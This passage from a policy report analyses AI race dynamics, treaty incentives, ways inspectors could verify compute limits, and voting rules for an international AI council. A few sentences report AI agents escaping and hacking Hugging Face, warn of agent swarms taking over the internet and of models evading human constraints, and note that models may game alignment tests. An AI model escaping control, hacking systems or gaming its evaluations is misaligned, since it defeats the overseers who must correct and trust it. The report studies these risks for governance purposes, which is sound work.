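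### More racers and more knowledge

A developer that stays in the race can still show some restraint by limiting how much safety work it skips. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a random level of skill and chooses how much safety work to skip. More skill and more skipped work both raise a team's score, and the highest score wins. The chance of disaster equals the share of safety work that the winner skipped.

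Suppose skill adds between 0 and 2 points to a team's score, skipping all safety work adds 1, and each team thinks a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The model then gives these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | No team knows any skill level | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because each has a smaller chance of winning safely, and so less to lose by taking risks. Knowledge of the teams' capabilities can also make it more dangerous, since a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. If everyone knows who is ahead, the leader skips just enough safety work to stay in front, which is nearly all of it when the runner-up is close.

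Hostility between teams also has a large effect on the risk. With two fully informed teams, the chance of disaster would fall from 42% to 23% if each thought a rival's safe victory half as good as its own, instead of worthless. This is an argument for promising, before anyone wins, to share the benefits of AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study one such promise, in which developers commit to giving away much of any enormous profit.

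The finding about knowledge suggests that a world body could make a race worse if it published what every developer can do without agreeing on limits. The same information could help to hold an agreement together, but the teams in the model have no way to make one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) summarises a study by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms can adjust their speed over time. In that study's model, low risk sustains endless racing and high risk rules it out, much as in the two tables above, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

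Gan, an economist, also uses a model to estimate how much a common limit could achieve. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing companies take 18 months to cover this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the pace for all three, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%. Forcing each company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without slowing the race, would reduce the chance only to 54%.

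The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures are illustrations, not forecasts. They are more useful for comparing policies. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

Gan finds that open source would also slow the race to the coordinated pace if every company published its findings immediately, because no company could get ahead. This offers some support for China's call for open-source AI. But real developers publish late and keep some research secret, so today's open-weight releases fall well short of Gan's condition.

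### Who would join a treaty?

An AI treaty could also fail because each state is tempted to leave the restraint to others. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental agreements, analysed this problem in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). In the simplest version, a state that restrains itself loses *c* and gives every state, itself included, a benefit *b*. Restraint is not worthwhile for one state alone, because *c* is larger than *b*. The stable coalition has the smallest number of members, *k*, for which *kb* is at least *c*.

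If each member's restraint benefits every state by *b* = 1 and reduces that member's own payoff by *c* = 2.5, two members would each receive 2 and lose 2.5, so they wouldn't restrain themselves. Three would each receive 3, a net gain of 0.5. None of them would leave, because the other two would then stop restraining themselves and everyone would get nothing. But a fourth state would not join, because it gets 3 outside the treaty and would net only 1.5 inside it. With ten such states, each would net 7.5 if all took part, but the treaty would stop at three members.

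This is discouraging for climate change, where nearly every country emits. Frontier AI is different because most of the computing power is in the United States and China. Suppose *b* is 1.5 instead of 1, so that two members each receive 3 and give up 2.5. If they are the only states that matter, neither can rely on others to show restraint, and either would end the agreement by leaving. A treaty between so few states is easier to sustain, provided that each values the other's restraint enough.

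A third state with a frontier developer would bring the problem back. It would receive 3 by staying out and a net 2 by joining, so it would stay out. A state that stays out of a climate agreement only saves money, but one that stays out of an AI agreement might overtake the members. Their restraint would then hurt them more every month until one of them resumed racing.

However, if superintelligence would endanger everyone no matter who built it, restraint might bring no benefit until the last serious developer stopped. Smallpox eradication worked this way, since one infected country could have reinfected the rest. A state outside the treaty would then gain nothing from the others' restraint unless it stopped too, and three states would be playing a stag hunt. States' beliefs about the risk therefore affect whether they join a treaty as well as whether they keep to it.

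Barrett's result also assumes that members notice a departure and respond before it does them much harm. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), finds that this gets harder over time because computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a secret project could pass the frozen frontier faster each year. If computing power doubled every six months and research sped up with its square root, as Gan assumes in the study of competing companies, an advance that took a year at the start of a pause would take about two weeks after five years. The time also shrinks when the two countries are closely matched. An agreement that is safe in its first year may therefore be unsafe by its fifth, though cheaper monitoring and faster responses can extend it.

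### What the companies have offered

The companies' leaders changed their public position in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had escaped and hacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet, and thought that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed giving independent evaluators employee-like access to every frontier company, setting common limits among companies in democracies, and coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

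Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed the idea, though Stokel-Walker notes that they did not help work out the details. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was ahead when he called for a slowdown. Limiting every company to the same pace would protect that lead, just as the deal that preserved A's lead suited A. This gives competitors a reason to distrust the remedy, although it does not make the danger less real.

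Anthropic's own commitments are much smaller than the change it wants. It has let in outside evaluators. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that it has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants governments to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's steps are real, because they require the company to give something up and outsiders can check at least some of them. But a company might accept a few weeks' delay whichever game it thought it was in.

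The essay that announced these steps, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that developers can make the risks very small if they work carefully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. The objection matters here because a government that believed both of Amodei's claims would see a prisoner's dilemma, with a low risk from racing and a heavy loss from coming second.

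On 30 November, the day the essay came out, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits would change over time. The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

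Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He added that relying on it could push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results and can make it more useful without making it better at predicting text. The two companies agree that limits are worth discussing, but have not agreed on a limit or even how to measure one. Amodei also notes that some coordination between competitors is legally difficult without government support.

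They are unlikely to get that support from Washington soon. Kratsios rejected new global structures at the Security Council on 23 September, although Altman warned at the same meeting that "We could lose control of the future to AI" (AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Guterres had called for "responsible pacing" the day before (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026), but he cannot impose it on anyone.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

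Chinese leaders now talk openly about losing control of AI. Xi Jinping told Trump at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

The same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

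The essay is good evidence that the high-risk view is respectable inside the Party, but weaker evidence that China would stop. A journal essay does not bind the government, and the country that is behind has the most to gain if both sides slow down. A similar American statement would be stronger evidence, because the United States would be risking its lead.

The two governments have also made some commitments, all modest. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that they agreed in Beijing in May to hold talks on AI safety. The first talks took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

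Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China established a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both sides, which suggests they negotiated the wording. The next round was due in November, and on the 24th the Chinese news organisation Caixin still described it as upcoming.

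*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

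After Shenzhen, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent described no way to check compliance, and Xinhua's report of the meeting does not mention the agreement. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) says China's official account described no specific safety mechanism.

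Both governments are still competing. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres outside China. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. In September Trump had described what was in effect a prisoner's dilemma, saying he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

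Two states can face different strategic games on different issues. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The 2026 talks fit that division quite well. Washington and Beijing have made progress on testing and incident reports, where each benefits if the other is careful and gives up little itself, but they have made no progress on slowing development.

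### What would settle the question?

The best test of whether rival states would stop racing would be to offer a limit that each side could check and that applied only while the other kept it. A government in a stag hunt would accept the offer, while one in a prisoner's dilemma would refuse it or look for a way to cheat. Neither government has publicly made such an offer. Amodei's legal waiting period could be a first attempt. Each country would require its developers to wait 60 days before using a new frontier model to build the next, and evaluators from both countries would work inside the companies. This would require only a small sacrifice, and each government's response would be much more informative than another statement about human control.

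A refusal would be harder to interpret, since a government might want to win or might not trust the inspectors. If it still refused when inspections were good enough to make it confident of catching a breach, the pessimists would have a much stronger case.

The dialogue could also show whether the two governments hold similar beliefs about the risk. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggests in its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two sides first agree on a definition of a major risk, then set deadlines for reporting incidents and agree on what to do when a side fails to report. A quick warning about an embarrassing failure would be especially good evidence of trust, because the government sending it would be giving its rival useful information about a weakness.

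Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. An agreement to delay even one large training run, with a way to verify that both sides complied, would be the first direct evidence that the two countries are willing to slow down together. Another general promise to keep AI under human control would not provide that evidence.

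## Could inspectors detect a breach?

Neither Washington nor Beijing would hold back its developers for long if it suspected the other of carrying on in secret. Inspectors using today's methods would probably find a very large hidden data centre, but they could easily miss a small one. They would also struggle to tell what a declared data centre was training without seeing its owner's secrets. How much these gaps matter depends on how much computing power a forbidden model needs, and that amount is falling.

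### What would inspectors count?

Nuclear inspectors know how much missing material should worry them. The IAEA calls eight kilograms of plutonium a "significant quantity". *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* explains that this figure allows for losses in manufacturing.

The agency also aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium within about a month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. These time limits differ because a state could turn some materials into a bomb much faster than others.

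An AI inspectorate would also need a quantity and a time limit, but governments have not agreed on what it should count.

| What inspectors count | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The most computing power a country could use | What the chips are doing |
| Power use | Where large data centres are and how hard they are working | Small sites, and whether a site runs AI at all |
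| Operations in a training run | How much computing went into a model | Better methods that get more out of each operation |
| Results of model tests | What a model can do | Models that nobody submits, and abilities the tests fail to bring out |

The number of computing operations is the closest equivalent to kilograms of plutonium, because inspectors can use it to work out how many chips a training run needs and for how long. But it is only a proxy for danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on operations because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to write a better rule.

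Tests measure danger more directly, but they are harder to trust. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. A model may also do well on alignment tests only because its training taught it to pass them.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The IAEA learned in Iraq that inspectors can verify what a country declares and still miss a secret weapons programme. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They accounted for the reactor fuel Iraq had declared, but they did not visit other buildings at the site that housed part of the weapons programme.

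After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. They found a programme with thousands of staff that had tried several ways of enriching uranium. One used calutrons, large magnetic machines that the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned as inefficient. Western governments had not expected anyone to revive them. A defector helped reveal the machines, and inspectors photographed Iraqi trucks carrying some of them away while soldiers fired warning shots.

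Inspections were also too infrequent, at about two a year. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a plan to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared fuel before inspectors could notice, but the Gulf War interrupted it.

The Additional Protocol of 1997 was the main response. States that accept it must also declare activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for traces of enriched uranium. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) distinguish the system before 1991 from later stages, in which the agency came to assess each state as a whole.

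An agency that inspected only declared data centres would repeat the mistake nuclear inspectors made before 1991, because a government could declare its known sites and train a forbidden model elsewhere. AI inspectors would also have no equivalent of the surface wipes used to detect uranium enrichment. Enrichment leaves particles that can last for years, but a finished training run leaves mainly files, which the owner can move or delete.

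The IAEA's limited inspections in the five recognised nuclear powers offer little guidance on whether inspectors could detect a breach of an AI agreement. The agency's conclusions for those countries cover only "selected facilities", according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. An AI agreement would need a much broader conclusion about at least the United States and China.

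### Finding the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the inspectors' work into tracking new chips, finding existing chips that are hidden, and checking that monitored chips are used within the rules. It compares eight sets of proposals, including a 2025 Oxford report led by Ben Harack, which combines a chip registry with inspectors, cameras, satellites and whistleblower protection. The proposals generally pay more attention to monitored sites than to finding hidden ones.

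New chips are the easiest to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory, and only three companies make the memory. A registry could follow each chip from the factory to a data centre. If a factory refused to cooperate, other countries could withhold equipment from it. Tracking chips this way would work only if the few countries that host these companies consented, but it requires no scientific breakthrough.

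Someone also has to check that the chips are where the registry lists them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests site visits and live video inspections. Serial numbers may be forged, but inspectors don't always need them. If a company has registered 10,000 chips at a building that could hold only 500, at least 9,500 of them must be somewhere else.

Existing chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But it had located the data centres for only 15% of the chips. It was looking for large, visible sites, so a determined search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips might still be unaccounted for.

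A million H100s would draw about a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor, so nobody could run them all secretly in one place. But 1% of them, or 10,000 chips, would fill a data centre of about the smallest size that satellites can reliably find. Such a site is recognisable because its cooling equipment looks unusually large for the building. One automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, and missed all four that used less.

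A site with 1,000 H100 chips could use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips would fit in a shipping container. Electricity records would not help inspectors much at these sizes, since millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as such a container. Even a site with 10,000 chips can look like a cryptocurrency mine or a factory to an electricity company.

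These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that tried might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult. They acknowledge that the 10,000-chip figure for satellites comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better.

If a registry captured every new chip, the stock of hidden chips would stop growing, and inspectors would only have to search thoroughly when the agreement began. Governments have a reason to start the registry before they agree on any limits, because each year without one adds chips that inspectors would later have to find.

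### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors could visit declared data centres now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors could count chips, attach seals and install cameras, but they could not tell by looking at a rack of chips whether it was answering customers' questions or training a new model.

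Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe three technical ways to tell the difference:

- **Security features in the chips** would keep a record of the work each chip did. This could give the most detailed evidence, but China would have to trust chips that American companies designed, and some existing chips might need replacing.
- **Network taps** would copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the work the owner declared. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres.
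- **Sensors** would measure things such as power use to estimate how much work the chips had done. Inspectors would rerun samples of the declared work on a secure computer to check that it was genuine. If the declared work added up to much less than the sensors suggested, the owner would have to explain the rest.

Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around all three until researchers solve a long list of problems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) has since made some progress by proposing to record all traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips. This would provide raw evidence about declared sites, but none about undeclared ones.

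Inspectors could also use cryptography. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that it produced a given answer. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Proving every answer would take far too much computation, but proving one in every 1,000, chosen at random afterwards, would add only about 7% to 10%. FlashProve could help show that a company was serving an approved model, but not whether it was training another one on different chips.

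Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is off much more easily than that it is doing only permitted work, so the bluntest rules are the easiest to check today. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a December survey of the field, David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. David is not a specialist, but Koopmanschap and Barten also treat a complete shutdown as the reliable fallback.

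This complicates the limits that companies have proposed. Amodei has proposed a waiting period before a new model may be used to help build the next one. That rule governs how a company uses its chips, so checking it would need either the unfinished technology or evaluators inside the company. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the engineers working on such technology as a small group. More money and some early pilot projects could therefore make a real difference.

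### Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence

The other three methods Baker and colleagues describe depend on people. Inspectors could interview staff, and governments could protect and reward whistleblowers. Intelligence agencies could intercept messages, recruit sources and break into computers. States could start using all three quickly, since none requires new hardware.

The chance of a whistleblower exposing a secret project would depend heavily on the project's size. Suppose each member of staff has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so within a year is 87% with 200 staff, but 18% with 20. A state could also choose loyal staff and threaten their families. As AI systems take over more research, a secret project may need fewer people, and so have fewer potential whistleblowers.

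Intelligence agencies can search without the other government's permission, but their evidence is hard to share. A government that published an intercepted message might lose the source, and other countries might still not believe it. Intelligence can also understate or overstate a weapons programme. Western agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991. In 2003 the American and British governments cited intelligence that Iraq had banned weapons. The IAEA had found no evidence that Iraq had resumed its nuclear programme, and searches after the invasion found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

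Combining detection methods helps if they fail for different reasons. If interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence each had an independent 40% chance of exposing a project, together they would have a 78% chance. But all three would be less likely to work against a very small, loyal team. Satellites or a chip registry would add more protection in that case, because they could reveal a building or a missing shipment even if nobody on the team talked.

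### How small a cluster could break the rules?

The time a secret training run would take is the number of operations divided by the product of the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the share of that speed the run achieves. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would allow outside monitored sites, could therefore perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would need about five years to reach the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. MIRI's estimate of two years assumes that the chips run at full speed.

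The table repeats the calculation for larger clusters, and for the much higher limit of 10²⁷ operations that some other proposals use.

| Hidden H100s | Approximate power | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁷ | Would satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kilowatts | 5 years | 5,000 years | No |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9.5 months | 790 years | No |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 79 years | Probably not |
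| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 8 years | Probably, unless someone concealed it |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 9.5 months | Very probably |

The 16-chip rule makes sense on these figures, since inspectors would have years to notice a violator using no more than 16 chips. The danger is a site with about 100 to 10,000 chips, which could exceed the lower limit of 10²⁴ operations within months or days without satellites detecting it. A limit of 10²⁷ would be far easier to enforce, because only an enormous site could reach it within a year. But it would also allow models trained with 1,000 times as many operations, which might be the ones the agreement was meant to prevent.

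More efficient training makes the problem worse. At the rate MIRI's researchers cite, training a model to a given capability takes a third as many operations each year. The next table shows the effect on a model that would take 10²⁴ operations to train today.

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 5 years | 29 days |
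| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months | 10 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 6.6 months | 3 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 2.2 months | 26 hours |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 7 days | 3 hours |

A violator with 16 chips would get the model sooner by waiting to start. Starting immediately would take five years, while waiting about 18 months for better methods and then training for 11 months would take about two and a half years in total. An inspectorate that kept its time limit fixed would gradually become unable to act before a secret run finished.

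Restrictions on research could preserve more of that time. If they slowed algorithmic improvement to 1.3-fold a year, 16 H100s would still need about 16 months after five years. But inspectors would then have to detect forbidden research as well as forbidden training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring known clusters cannot rule out work on better algorithms in small secret data centres. A state that found a better method would have good reason to keep it secret, so the inspectorate might not know that its ceiling had become too high.

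### When inspectors can't show their evidence

Inspectors might learn what they need to know and still be unable to convince anyone else. The closest example so far is an assessment of Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or three times.

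METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it did so because the information could accelerate other developers. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, which a treaty body would need in order to decide how quickly to lower its ceiling.

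Anthropic's reason is serious, but the company being assessed also decided what the public could see. METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions existed and to describe them in general terms. That is better than saying nothing, but readers still have to trust METR's central judgement.

METR also depended on Anthropic's cooperation in other ways. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An international inspectorate would need rights that its hosts could not withdraw during an inspection.

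An earlier METR review went more smoothly but was less thorough. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied solely on the company's internal risk report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their work but did neither. Two reviews can't establish a rule, but a company will have more to withhold from a report when the reviewers have seen more.

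Even with access, inspectors might not reach a clear verdict. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but they would have to argue about whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. Outsiders could not follow that argument if the evidence was secret.

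A committee of the British House of Commons ran into the same obstacle when it asked for the full report on 27 November. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. If Anthropic agrees, legislators will be able to check METR's reasoning without publishing it. It would be much harder to share a confidential copy with Chinese officials, who might learn the methods that Anthropic wants to protect.

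Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a similar problem with nuclear weapons. They developed equipment that could measure material from a weapon and show only a green or red light, so inspectors could check the material without learning the weapon's design. The governments never put the system into regular use. Baker and colleagues suggest a comparable system for AI. A computer that both sides have secured would examine a developer's models, data and code but release only the result of an agreed test. Each side would still need to convince itself that the other had not tampered with the computer.

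In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a team of Chinese and Western researchers, argue that verification could give the US and Chinese governments more confidence in shared commitments and let them cooperate on a wider range of risks.

### What trial would settle the question?

Estimates on paper can't show how well inspectors would do against an opponent trying to fool them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) and Baker and colleagues both call for red-teaming, in which one group tries to defeat a system so its designers can find the weaknesses.

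The most informative trial would involve both frontier states. Each would hide clusters of about 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips on its own territory and run harmless training jobs on them. Operators at some declared data centres would disguise a training run as ordinary customer traffic. Inspectors from the other country would look for the hidden clusters and disguised runs, using only the powers and equipment the treaty would give them. To measure false alarms, the trial would include some suspicious-looking sites that were innocent. A separate team would try to extract trade secrets from whatever the inspectors took home.

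The inspectors would need to succeed many times, because a few successes could be luck. If they found 29 out of 29 hidden clusters of a given size, the organisers could be 95% confident that the method missed fewer than one in ten under those conditions. Speed would matter as much as the success rate. A 1,000-chip cluster could perform 10²⁴ operations in 29 days but would need more than nine months to perform 10²⁵, so finding it after six weeks would be too late to enforce a ceiling of 10²⁴ but early enough for a ceiling of 10²⁵.

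If the United States and China refused, some signatories of the Call for Control could run a smaller trial among themselves. It would test the equipment and the inspectors' procedures, but not how well a great power could hide a project with help from its intelligence services.

The results would also show how low a limit on computation governments could enforce. If inspectors repeatedly failed to find 1,000-chip clusters within a year, a cluster of that size could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations before anyone noticed, 13 times the limit in MIRI's draft. Governments would then have to improve their inspection methods before relying on a limit that low, or accept that a state could break it in secret.

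## Who should sit on the council, and how should votes count?

If inspectors found a hidden cluster, the council would have to decide how to respond, and the outcome would depend on which states have seats and how large a majority they need. If a majority of states could bind the United States and China, both would probably stay out, but giving each a veto would let either block action against itself.

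### A club or a universal body?

A small club can act quickly because fewer governments have to agree. Suppose a body decides by consensus and each member is independently 99% likely to accept a proposal. A club of 12 would then agree 89% of the time, but a body of 193 only 14% of the time. A club of frontier states would also cover most of the world's AI computing power.

But a club's rules apply only within its members' borders, so a developer that disliked them could move to a non-member country. Most countries have had little or no part in making AI rules so far. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that 118 of the UN's 193 members were absent from all seven major AI governance initiatives it counted, and only seven countries took part in all of them.

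Membership may also affect what a body works on. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 AI governance bodies and agreements. Those that screen members for shared values tend to concentrate on rights and safety, while those open to every state give more weight to development and sovereignty. The sample is small, and founders usually choose the members and the agenda together, so membership may not be what causes the difference. Still, a council that began by focusing on safety and later admitted 150 more states should expect pressure to spend more time on access to AI.

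### Starting small and opening later

The founders of the IAEA combined the two approaches. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) describes how the United States began drafting the Statute with seven other countries, then negotiated it in a group of 12 that included the Soviet Union, India and Brazil. Eighty-six states met in New York in September 1956 to consider the result. The 12 defended their compromise on the agency's Board and kept it almost intact. The Statute took effect in July 1957, less than two years after the United States had sent its draft to other governments.

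States that were not founding members can still join the IAEA. Under its Statute, the Board recommends an applicant and the General Conference approves it, after both have judged the state "able and willing" to meet its obligations. An AI council could set more specific conditions, such as requiring an applicant to limit training runs in its own law, register its large chip clusters and admit inspectors.

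A state that meets the conditions should have a right to join, because founders may otherwise reject applicants for political reasons. *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 60 vetoes by permanent members of the Security Council against applications to join the UN, 51 of them by the Soviet Union.

### Four ways to count states' votes

| Institution | Voting rule | Who can block a decision |
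|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Nine of 15 votes, with no permanent member against | Any of the five permanent members, or any seven members that withhold their votes |
| IAEA Board of Governors | Usually a simple majority of those voting | Half of those voting |
| IMF | Votes roughly follow economic size; the biggest changes need 85% | The United States alone, on the biggest changes |
| Montreal Protocol | Two thirds of those voting, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others | Half of either group, or just over a third of all those voting |

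The Security Council's veto was the concession that brought the great powers into the UN. In 1945 Australia tried to narrow it but lost the vote 20 to 10, because other delegations feared that the conference would fail without it, according to Wikipedia's *United Nations Security Council*. None of the five permanent members has left since, but the Council often can't act when one of them objects. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend UN monitoring of sanctions on Iran, although 11 of the 15 members supported it, as Massoud (2026) reported in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*.

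A veto can also end a mission sooner than anyone planned. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) describes two draft resolutions to extend the UN's 35-year-old peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara, an American one until April 2027 and a Russian one until October 2027. Russia vetoed the first, the second got only three votes, and the mission's mandate expired the next day. If AI inspectors needed a new mandate every year, any state with a veto could end their work by blocking the renewal. A permanent mandate would avoid this.

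No member of the IAEA's Board has a veto. In June 2025, 19 of its 35 members voted to find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, over the objections of Russia and China. The states most advanced in nuclear technology get seats instead of a veto. Each year the outgoing Board designates the top ten, plus the most advanced state in any region those ten leave out. The General Conference elects the other 22 members.

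This arrangement keeps expertise on the Board, but governments have fought over the seats from the start. At the 1956 talks India's delegate warned of "a colonial situation" if industrial countries dominated the Board. On the first Board, the designated seat for Africa and the Middle East went to apartheid South Africa. In 1999 members agreed to enlarge the Board, but two thirds of them must ratify the change and, as Mayhew notes, it has still not taken effect.

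An AI council would find "most advanced" even harder to apply, because the leading models change every few months. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) suggests judging countries by their region, technical capabilities, research infrastructure and experience in governing AI, and reviewing the criteria periodically. These criteria could favor different countries, since a state might have an excellent regulator but no frontier developer.

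Weighted voting is also slow to reflect change. The United States has 16.5% of the IMF's votes, just enough to block any decision that needs 85%. China produced 17.7% of the world's economic output in 2024 but has only about 6% of the votes. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) says many people see China's dissatisfaction with its share as one reason it created the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4% of the votes.

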